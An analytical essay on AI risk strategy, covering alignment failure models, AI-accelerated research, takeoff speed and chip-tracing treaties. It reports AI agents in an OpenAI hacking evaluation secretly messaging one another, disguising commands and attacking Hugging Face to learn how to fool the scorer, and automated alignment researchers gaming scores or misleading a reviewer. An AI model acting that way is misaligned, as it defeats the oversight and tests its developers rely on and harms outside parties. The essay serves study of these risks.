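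His answer is for people to become part of the superintelligence. Developers would begin with AI tools that respond constantly to their users. Brain-computer interfaces would then shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds. In *bci/acc*, the AI researcher Trent McConaghy also presents brain-computer interfaces as a way to manage the risk from AI and then explore the cosmos. For transhumanists, this strategy would achieve their goal and protect people along the way.

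The biggest problem is speed, because an AI company can improve its next model in months, while a brain implant needs surgery and years of trials. Buterin himself predicts that in any competition, civilisations that let AI decide will outperform those that insist on human control. A merged mind would be at the same disadvantage if its human part slowed it down. Merging might therefore need a long pause in independent AI, as embryo editing does. Implants would also let attackers read or alter thoughts, so Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work.

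### If one system could defeat every defence

The hardest case for this position is a misaligned system that can defeat all defences. Giving it to more people then gives the world more chances to lose. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. Suppose also that a sole holder has a 10 per cent chance of using it to seize power, and that this danger disappears when a hundred people hold it. The chance of catastrophe is then:

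| | One holder | A hundred holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No working defences | 11% | 63% |
| Defences stop 99% of escaped systems | 10% | 1% |

With these numbers, spreading the system is safer than a monopoly only if defences stop more than about 89 per cent of escapes. If they stop none, spreading the system is far more dangerous.

Defenders of the position have two replies. Casper doubts that such a system is likely, partly because the upper limit of intelligence may not be very high and partly because existing power structures are hard to overthrow. Buterin takes the case more seriously, but answers that no monopoly or ban will last because the necessary computing keeps getting cheaper. In his view, dangerous AI will spread, and the choice is whether to build defences before it does. This is a good argument for building defences, but a weaker one for spreading the most capable models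 before those defences exist.

Whether defences could stop nine escapes in ten depends on the balance between attack and defence. An AI could attack by hacking computers, starting a pandemic or persuading people, and it needs only one of these to work. If it tries all three, and the defences against each are independent, each defence has to hold about 96 per cent of the time for the three together to stop 89 per cent of escapes.

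Computer security may have the best prospects. Vitalik Buterin argues that an AI able to prove major mathematical theorems could also prove that a program is secure (CoinGape, *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*). He has almost 90 per cent of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so he would lose heavily if he were wrong. But he concedes that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. He has also warned that AI could weaken the cryptography itself (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). Most software today has not been proved secure, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

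Biological threats look harder to defend against. Even in Buterin's optimistic vision, a vaccine arrives a month after an outbreak begins, so clean air and masks would have to limit the spread until then. A reader of the 2023 essay pointed out that its success stories, such as smog and the ozone layer, were problems that people had years to fix. People might not have that long to respond to a superintelligence.

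The balance also depends on whether one developer can pull far ahead. If many developers have AI of similar strength, defenders can use theirs to find weaknesses first and to watch for an escape. Casper is reassured that the United States did not rule the world in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. But unlike a nuclear weapon, a leading AI might build its own successor while its rivals were still catching up. Buterin meant his hardware switch for such an emergency. He thinks cutting computing power to a tenth or a hundredth could decide whether people defeat a runaway AI, but most of the world's industrial AI chips would need the switch before the emergency began.

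## How hard alignment is, and whether AI can help in time

Supporters of a halt and supporters of careful building differ most over how hard alignment is. In the earlier example, Ann gave careful building a 30 per cent chance of a good future and Ben gave it 80 per cent, though they valued the outcomes identically. Estimates like these come from two models of how training goes wrong, which differ on whether misalignment becomes visible while people can still correct it.

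### Two models of failure

MIRI thinks training may give a system goals that produce good behaviour only under training conditions, a view that could be called the late-failure model. Developers could fix every fault they find in a weak system without changing those goals, and by the time the mismatch showed, the system could stop people from correcting it. This could happen without a sudden leap in ability. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's summary, says that if AI eventually outsmarts people and its goals do not match theirs, it makes no difference whether this takes a day or a hundred years.

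The catch-and-fix approach guides much of Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares it to the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and then audit it in several largely independent ways, for example by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Monitoring after release gives them further chances to catch problems. The approach is a bet that this loop will probably end after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model which no longer sets off warnings is very likely to be aligned.

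The bet on the final model depends on how often training succeeds in the first place. Suppose each check catches 70 per cent of misaligned models, independently of the other checks, and never rejects an aligned one. Developers retrain until a model passes everything. The chance that the model they accept is misaligned is then:

| | Half of training attempts succeed | One attempt in a hundred succeeds |
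| --- | --- | --- |
| Two checks | 8% | 90% |
| Six checks | 0.07% | 7% |
| Any number of checks, if misaligned models can evade them all | 50% | 99% |

Someone who thinks training usually comes close to aligning a model will be content with a handful of checks, but someone who thinks it almost never does will expect the same procedure to pick out a well-disguised failure. The essay acknowledges that retrying creates this danger by favouring models that happen to slip past the checks. It predicts that about half a dozen good checks will be enough for systems at roughly the level of human experts, but that both of its bets will start to fail for systems that reason much better than people.

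Neither side relies on today's methods to align a superintelligence. The two sides disagree about whether people can first build AIs they can trust to do alignment research, and whether those AIs would finish that research before someone built a more capable system.

Part of MIRI's pessimism is about how people will behave, rather than about the machines. The outsider's summary describes this as the most underrated source of disagreement. Optimists imagine a good team thinking a problem through, while MIRI's leaders expect rivalries, poor communication and cut corners, so they could expect a bad outcome even if alignment were fairly easy.

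### What each model predicted before 2025

Both models are old enough to have a record, although their supporters rarely stated predictions precisely enough to score.

| Prediction | What happened by late 2026 | Which model it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late failure: AI will satisfy the training signal in ways its makers did not intend | Models cheat on tasks, and the cheating has become more elaborate | Both, since catch-and-fix also expects faults |
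| Late failure: capable systems will seek access and resources, and resist correction | Some training methods produced models that tried to subvert human control in experiments, and agents collected passwords and access in July 2026 | Late failure, though people saw it happen |
| Late failure, in Yudkowsky's 2008 version: ability will leap suddenly | Progress was rapid but largely steady | Catch-and-fix, though late failure does not need a leap |
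| Catch-and-fix, in Goertzel's version: early systems will be safe to study and danger will be visible | Researchers studied several generations of models and found many faults | Catch-and-fix so far |
| Catch-and-fix, in Christiano's version: trial and error on weaker systems will teach a great deal | Researchers reduced many known faults | Both, until someone tests the lessons on much stronger systems |

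People still disagree about what early alignment researchers predicted about human values. According to the outsider's summary, these researchers expected it to be very hard to explain human values to a machine, yet language models turned out to understand them rather well. A commenter replied that in 2004 Yudkowsky did not rank choosing something good for an AI to do as the hardest problem. A model can describe human values accurately without pursuing them, so its understanding is good news mainly for people who thought the hard part was describing those values.

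### The attack on Hugging Face

The most informative event so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an AI agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal store, and on 8 July one agent used the store to leave messages that other agents could read.

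Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised the command it was running, though only on a small scale. The investigators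 had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes, so they could have missed things.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, but the agents soon rebuilt the message board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

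### How each side reads the attack

Someone who believes in catch-and-fix can point to specific causes and useful safeguards. OpenAI names four causes: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The cheating and the communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical.

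Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. On this reading, OpenAI already had most of what it needed but failed to switch it on. But OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

Someone who believes in late failure will notice that the first repair removed the messages but not the agents' tendency to send them. The agents' aims had also spread well beyond their own tasks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) how agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams led to the habit of unauthorised communication. On that account, the agents kept cooperating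 in harmful ways because training had rewarded cooperation where it was useful, which resembles MIRI's example of the taste for sugar. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better safeguards will not be enough, that developers must fix the training itself, and that nobody knows how.

The attack is fairly good evidence that people can spot present-day misalignment early, since people at OpenAI saw it about six weeks before the break-in. It is stronger evidence for MIRI's low opinion of organisations, because the company did not act on the warning. It is weaker evidence on the central question of whether goals that seem sound will fail later, because these agents did not seem sound. They were trying to pass a test, and they wrote down what they were doing.

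Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI's repairs fix the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions that METR wants outsiders to investigate, along with whether bad behaviour emerges suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it. OpenAI has begun training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In September, however, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This result fits both views, because testing caught the fault before release, but the fault was there two months after the attack.

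The catch-and-fix reading also relies on being able to follow what a model is thinking. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the attack, so their success on the same attack probably overstates how well they work. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have targeted human investigators instead. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If that continues, the checks in the table above will catch fewer misaligned models just as those models become more dangerous.

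### AI that does alignment research

Under Plan A, Plan C and Anthropic's strategy, AI would do much of the alignment work. At Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a modest version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

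For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on several tests. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities, and they hid one test for each fault from the agents.

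For all ten faults, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement was often partial. In comparison runs on agreeing with users' mistakes, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. When the agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, as someone who believes in late failure would expect.

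Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The cost still matters, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

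Another experiment is closer to what the companies hope to do. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker AI can apparently do a good deal to align a somewhat stronger one, at least on faults that the trainer looks for and the audit tests for.

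Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the reported results came from this cheating. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

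This is the best evidence yet that AI can help with faults that people can already measure. It barely tests the late-failure model, in which the fatal fault will not show up in the measurements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody has a test for a new kind of fault, the agents have nothing to work on. They also expect harder faults to appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment slower. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because developers get quicker feedback on capability.

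One commenter on the outsider's summary added to MIRI's doubts about relying on AI for this work, arguing that any process that could produce an AI creative enough to help with the hardest parts would probably already be producing something smarter. The summary's author answered that developers could shut the system down and adjust it while it passed slowly through the human level, but this would not work if the passage were fast.

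### How fast AI might improve itself

Takeoff speed limits how many times developers can find and fix a fault before a mistake becomes irreversible. Suppose mistakes would become irreversible in three years at today's pace, and finding and fixing each fault takes six months. Developers then get six attempts. If progress becomes ten times faster, the three years shrink to 3.6 months, too short for even one attempt. If AI also makes repairs five times faster, developers get three. The number of attempts therefore depends on how much finding and fixing faults speeds up compared with making AI more capable.

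OpenAI took about eight weeks after first seeing its agents' behaviour to understand what they had done. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, it would advance as much in those eight weeks as it now does in about a year and a half.

Companies have already handed much of the work to AI. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's index of research automation. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures who does the work rather than how much faster it goes. METR provided more direct evidence of speed in November, when it found that AI's help had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving.

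A one-off doubling is very different from progress that keeps accelerating by itself. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), self-accelerating progress requires the feedback from more capable AI to better algorithms to outweigh the fact that each discovery usually makes the next one harder. This happens if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, with no extra people or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the equivalent figure has been well below 1 per cent.

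Their condition comes down to three numbers, which must multiply to more than 1:

**r × s × c > 1**

- *r* is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- *s* is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability.
- *c* is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues take this to be about 6.5.

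If r is about 1, s has to exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 15 per cent, the threshold Cunningham and colleagues report. They estimate that s has been about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents. The loop is therefore about 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be, and they think it is getting stronger. Progress can still be fast below the threshold, because AI can speed up research considerably and companies are still adding people and chips.

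The estimate depends heavily on the assumed return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of this return of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. These estimates treat computing power differently, so the comparison is rough, but a return of 1.9 would lower the threshold to about 8 per cent, which AI would already have passed. A return of 1.2 would put it at about 13 per cent. Much of the missing information, such as how companies divide their research budgets between people and computing, is in the companies' own accounts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also notes that evaluations measure parts of the loop but do not yet show how an improvement in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

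Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI did all the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Training time could slow this down, since some training runs take three months or more. Useful data may also run short outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows whether experiments will need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

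Takeoff speed should matter more to people who plan to catch and fix faults than to MIRI. MIRI would expect failure even in a slow takeoff, because its model does not depend on speed. *Putting up Bumpers* relies on developers having enough time to make early systems demonstrably safe. A fast takeoff would therefore undermine the catch-and-fix strategy even if every fault were fixable in principle, which is one reason Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

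### Evidence that would move each side

Anthropic says in its essay that it would count against catch-and-fix if developers kept "failing in consistent ways", and that they should then change plans and explain why alignment does not seem tractable. It also proposes a contest in which researchers who know every check deliberately build a misaligned model to get past them. If the model got through, that would cast doubt on the checks, but catching it would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Anthropic also reports essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. One clear case would seriously weaken the argument for catch-and-fix. The July attack does not qualify, because OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour when the company finally ran them on it.

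On the other side, Yudkowsky's comparison to alchemists is a reason not to rely on expert agreement. A better test would be whether researchers can correctly predict how a model's goals will change when it becomes much more capable. If AI systems repeatedly stayed aligned through large gains in ability without new fixes, and new tests found no hidden faults, the late-failure model would be harder to defend. MIRI could still reply that none of those systems had been able to take over.

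In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months AI agents would probably be able to set themselves up secretly inside an AI company and keep running there. If they cannot do this by the end of February 2027, she will have overestimated how fast AI agents are improving. If a group of agents does this and the company's monitors quickly find and remove it, catch-and-fix will have passed a harder test than any so far.

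## Whether a slowdown would hold, and what delay costs

Finding and fixing faults takes time, and people on both sides of the alignment dispute would like more of it, but they disagree about whether anyone can get it. In the earlier example, Ann gave a treaty a 50 per cent chance of holding and Ben gave it 10 per cent. Even a slowdown that held might add too little time to matter, or do more harm than good.

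### Tracing the chips

Rivals who agree to slow down need a way to catch cheating, and AI hardware is hard to hide. The biggest data centres are the size of small cities and use the output of whole power plants. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another.

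Under the plan Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A*, as under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would control the supply of new chips and use sales records to find those already sold. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Governments would then move nearly all chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors could check that monitoring equipment was working.

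Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Kokotajlo puts the first monitoring hardware at under $10 billion, and expects monitoring to add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But Alexander thinks the equipment would take one to two years to develop. The tracing estimates also come from people who want the plan to go ahead, and nobody has tested them against a country trying to hide its chips.

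### How far a secret project could get

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade. This is plausible, because work that would occupy all the world's chips for two months would occupy 1.5 per cent of them for about 11 years.

Better algorithms would shorten that. If they became three times as efficient every year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the hidden chips could do as much after four years as the whole original stock could at the start. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, this would take about ten years. A decade of safety therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress as well as finding the chips.

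Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which might help a secret project. One reader of *AI 2040* asked why such a project, able to read every discovery, would need ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in about one. Part of the answer is that governments would steer companies towards larger training runs, which a project with few chips couldn't copy. Companies would also have less reason to look for better algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret.

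Another reader doubted this last point, because Google's researchers freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The reader also thought researchers would probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Alexander accepts that nobody could verify a deal once a university-sized computer could train dangerous AI. He thinks governments have at most a few decades before that happens.

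Some readers would go further than either treaty and destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. One of Plan A's defenders thought this might be as good as Plan A, but pointed out that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips matters more when few others remain. Talks about restarting AI might still be dragging on in 2040, by which time a secret project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. Under Plan A, the same project would have to outdo much stronger AI in the open data centres.

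### What Washington and Beijing have said

Inspections help only if governments want them. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports the reactions to Amodei's first pacing essay in September 2026. President Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded to Amodei's warnings about China by saying that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would serve no one's interests. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a harsher reaction from the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance.

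Amodei had paired his slowdown with tighter limits on chip sales to China, so Beijing was rejecting a plan designed to keep it behind. It is unclear from its statements how it would respond to an offer of equal limits, such as Plan A. But Trump's objection applies even more strongly to Plan A, because enforced parity would end the US lead he wants to keep.

According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, Amodei's essay lists four possible levels of international cooperation: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, shared tests before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. He thinks a general slowdown or pause is unlikely soon because it is hard to verify and someone might cheat. The AI Futures estimates address this objection, so the dispute is partly about engineering that someone could test.

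### The size of the American lead

Without a deal, the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. Kokotajlo also doubts that China would, so he expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

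Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but he puts the United States' lead over China at 6 to 12 months. That is too short for two extra years, and it allows one only if the lead is the full 12 months and the United States uses all of it. He would therefore need chip controls to widen the lead, or an agreement with China after all.

The gaps between companies within the United States are even smaller. Amodei says the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in its safety framework in 2025, saying it might relax its own requirements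 if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

### How much time each measure buys

On 1 December 2026, Lifland published estimates of what Amodei's measures would achieve, based on the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Full automation of that research means AI that matches the best human researchers.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
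| --- | --- | --- |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve later ones | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| The same, with a 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run, Lifland gives a single figure: dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later.

These are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for the 14-day wait assume it stays in force throughout the takeoff. Lifland thinks the figure for the training run is slightly too low. It is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, which includes much of the work that makes models more capable.

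A waiting period before researchers can use a new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because they can still use the previous model. Suppose each new model would let them work 25 per cent faster, but they have to wait 75 days before using it. In those 75 days they do what the new model would have helped them do in 60, so they lose 15 days. Over four such models in a row, they would lose about two months. The delay is greater if the wait is longer or if each model is a bigger improvement on the last.

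Two months is about as long as OpenAI took to understand its agents' behaviour after first noticing it. The legal waiting period might therefore give a company enough time to investigate one serious problem, but hardly enough to develop a new field of research. If only one company waited and a rival was close behind, the world would gain less than the table suggests. A voluntary rule is also hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day rule.

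### Whether slowing down at home is enough

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks Amodei asks for far too little. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, though he notes that Amodei never says so outright. The AI Futures Project thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. That is much longer than any estimate of the American lead.

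Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. American companies should resume only if China seems determined to race no matter what, and then as slowly as they can without losing, while the government looks for ways to slow China down.

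This plan would use up some of the lead to send a signal that China might ignore. Diplomacy is also slow. Negotiators took about 20 months to get from the interim nuclear deal with Iran in November 2013 to the final agreement in July 2015, which is longer than Amodei's estimate of the whole lead. Kokotajlo's model is instead the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Their staffs were in constant touch and planned together despite deep distrust, without first settling everything in one document. But both countries were already at war with a common enemy, while the United States and China do not yet agree that AI is a common threat.

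Lifland and Amodei also prefer different tools. Amodei wants regulators to block any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. Lifland supports giving governments that power, but expects bitter arguments over how to use it because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that a company could be required to keep 80 per cent of its computing power for customers, leaving at most 20 per cent for research.

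Such a limit on computing would leave officials fewer difficult judgements to make. That would partly address a complaint by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei talks a great deal about aligning AI but never about aligning the regulators. But the limit would also slow a careful company as much as a reckless one.

People disagree about a domestic slowdown largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei's measures and the American lead might be enough if a year of work on current models would make the next ones safe, but they would fail if that work took ten years, even if every company complied.

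### If the deal breaks down

A deal could provide those years only if it lasted. Lifland puts the chance that it would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 40 per cent chance of surviving ten years intact, but only a 1 or 2 per cent chance of surviving 46 years, the shortest halt in the earlier estimate for embryo editing. Ann, who needed better than 25 per cent, could support the ten-year deal but not the longer halt, and Ben would reject both. Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic, though, because a treaty that has lasted 20 years has probably become harder to abandon.

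Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine. That treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Both arrangements ended for political reasons, and better ways of counting warheads or centrifuges probably wouldn't have saved them. An AI slowdown could fail for the same reasons even if chips were tracked perfectly.

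Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he thinks it would leave people better prepared if the deal collapsed. If each deal failed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time using steadily better AI for alignment research and for improving political decisions, and would have studied systems closer to the dangerous ones. Under Plan S, they would have had three extra years but much less help from AI. Lifland also guesses that Plan S would be more likely to collapse, because the better AI available under Plan A could produce technologies that keep a deal stable. He is not confident about this, since rapid progress could also be destabilising.

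Other participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that Plan S gives governments a simple rule, which is to train nothing more capable until there is very strong agreement that it is safe. Under Plan A, governments would have to keep judging which new models are safe, for years and across dozens of companies, while a growing stock of chips would make any new race faster. One participant doubts that AI could help enough with the hardest alignment research to justify building models so close to dangerous levels of capability. The same participant thinks that allowing any new models might weaken the deal, because "no new models" is an obvious place to draw the line.

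Lifland concedes that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong. If he thought a collapse very unlikely, he would rate the two plans as close, with Plan S possibly better. His preferred version of Plan S would halt progress for at least three to five years and then resume more slowly than Plan A. Even with a very stable deal, he would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangers in the meantime.

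### People who die while they wait

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, counting only people alive today. A 46-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 34 points. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent could accept such a halt, but someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent could not, because the halt could cut it by at most 20 points. If future generations also count, a much smaller cut would be enough, and whether to count them is a question of value.

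The calculation overstates the harm of waiting, since even a superintelligence would not end all deaths at once. People would also keep using existing models if development of new ones stopped. Rodriguez thinks today's AI could still transform science and medicine, and Kokotajlo expects even AI frozen at its present level to change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. Under Plan A, AI would advance much further beyond today's level before the main pause.

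Kokotajlo used the analogy of Russian roulette, while Bostrom prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. The patient is in danger either way, but may do better to wait if the surgeons are improving quickly.

How long to delay AI depends on how much each further year reduces its risk. Suppose the first year of delay cuts the risk by 3 percentage points, and each later year cuts it by a fifth less than the year before. If AI could prevent other catastrophes that carry a risk of 0.2 points a year, delay remains worthwhile for 13 years. Also counting the people who die each year reduces that to six years. Alexander makes the same kind of comparison for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay, and concludes that AI should be delayed for decades at most.

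### Whether a halt would ever end

For transhumanists, the worst outcome of a halt would be that it became permanent. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks many of her colleagues worry about this far too much. She compares them to someone on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Refusing to stop for fear of a permanent halt also implies that the present generation will act much more sensibly than later ones, and so has to decide for them. She adds that stopping too much AI would do very little harm compared with stopping too little.

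Three weeks later, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this view, recent progress depends on huge investment, which continues only while investors expect more progress. A pause would drive investors away, and restarting would be hard even if everyone still wanted the technology. This is a good answer to the remark about forgetting, because people could remember what AI offers and still be unable to raise the money.

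But the essay also accepts that chips would keep getting cheaper in the long run. If so, a later generation could start again with much less money, and the halt would be long rather than permanent. The essay's argument is stronger against MIRI's draft treaty, which would also restrict research on better AI chips. There is little market evidence so far. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced its six-week delay, but index funds had to buy them that day for other reasons. The response to such a short delay is also a poor guide to how investors would treat one lasting six years.

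A participant in the discussion of Plan S argued that a halt is feasible because the world has held back human cloning and, to a lesser degree, nuclear power. The same examples suggest that a halt can last. Few people want a cloned child, so the ban on cloning is weak evidence of how long a halt would last for a technology that might cure ageing. Nuclear power is a more worrying case, because it offered large benefits and many countries still built very little of it for decades. However, other countries never stopped building reactors, and some that stopped have started again. An AI treaty would require every country to stop together, so no country could show the others the benefits of continuing.

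Grace's argument is convincing about "forever" but weaker about a halt of 50 or 100 years. Most people alive today would die before such a halt ended, so for those who hope to escape ageing, it would be no different from a permanent one.

### What would settle these questions

Two friendly governments could test the tracing estimates by having one hide chips while the other searched for them. If inspectors found 90 per cent instead of 98.5, the ten years calculated above for efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year would shrink to less than six. It is harder to test whether China wants a deal, but a formal American offer of equal limits would reveal more than another round of statements from both sides about who is ahead.

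Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide the first real data on waiting periods. If METR's evaluators inside the company compared the pace of work before and after researchers gained access to each new model, they could check whether the AI Futures estimates are roughly right. They would also see how much capability research the company had classed as safety work.

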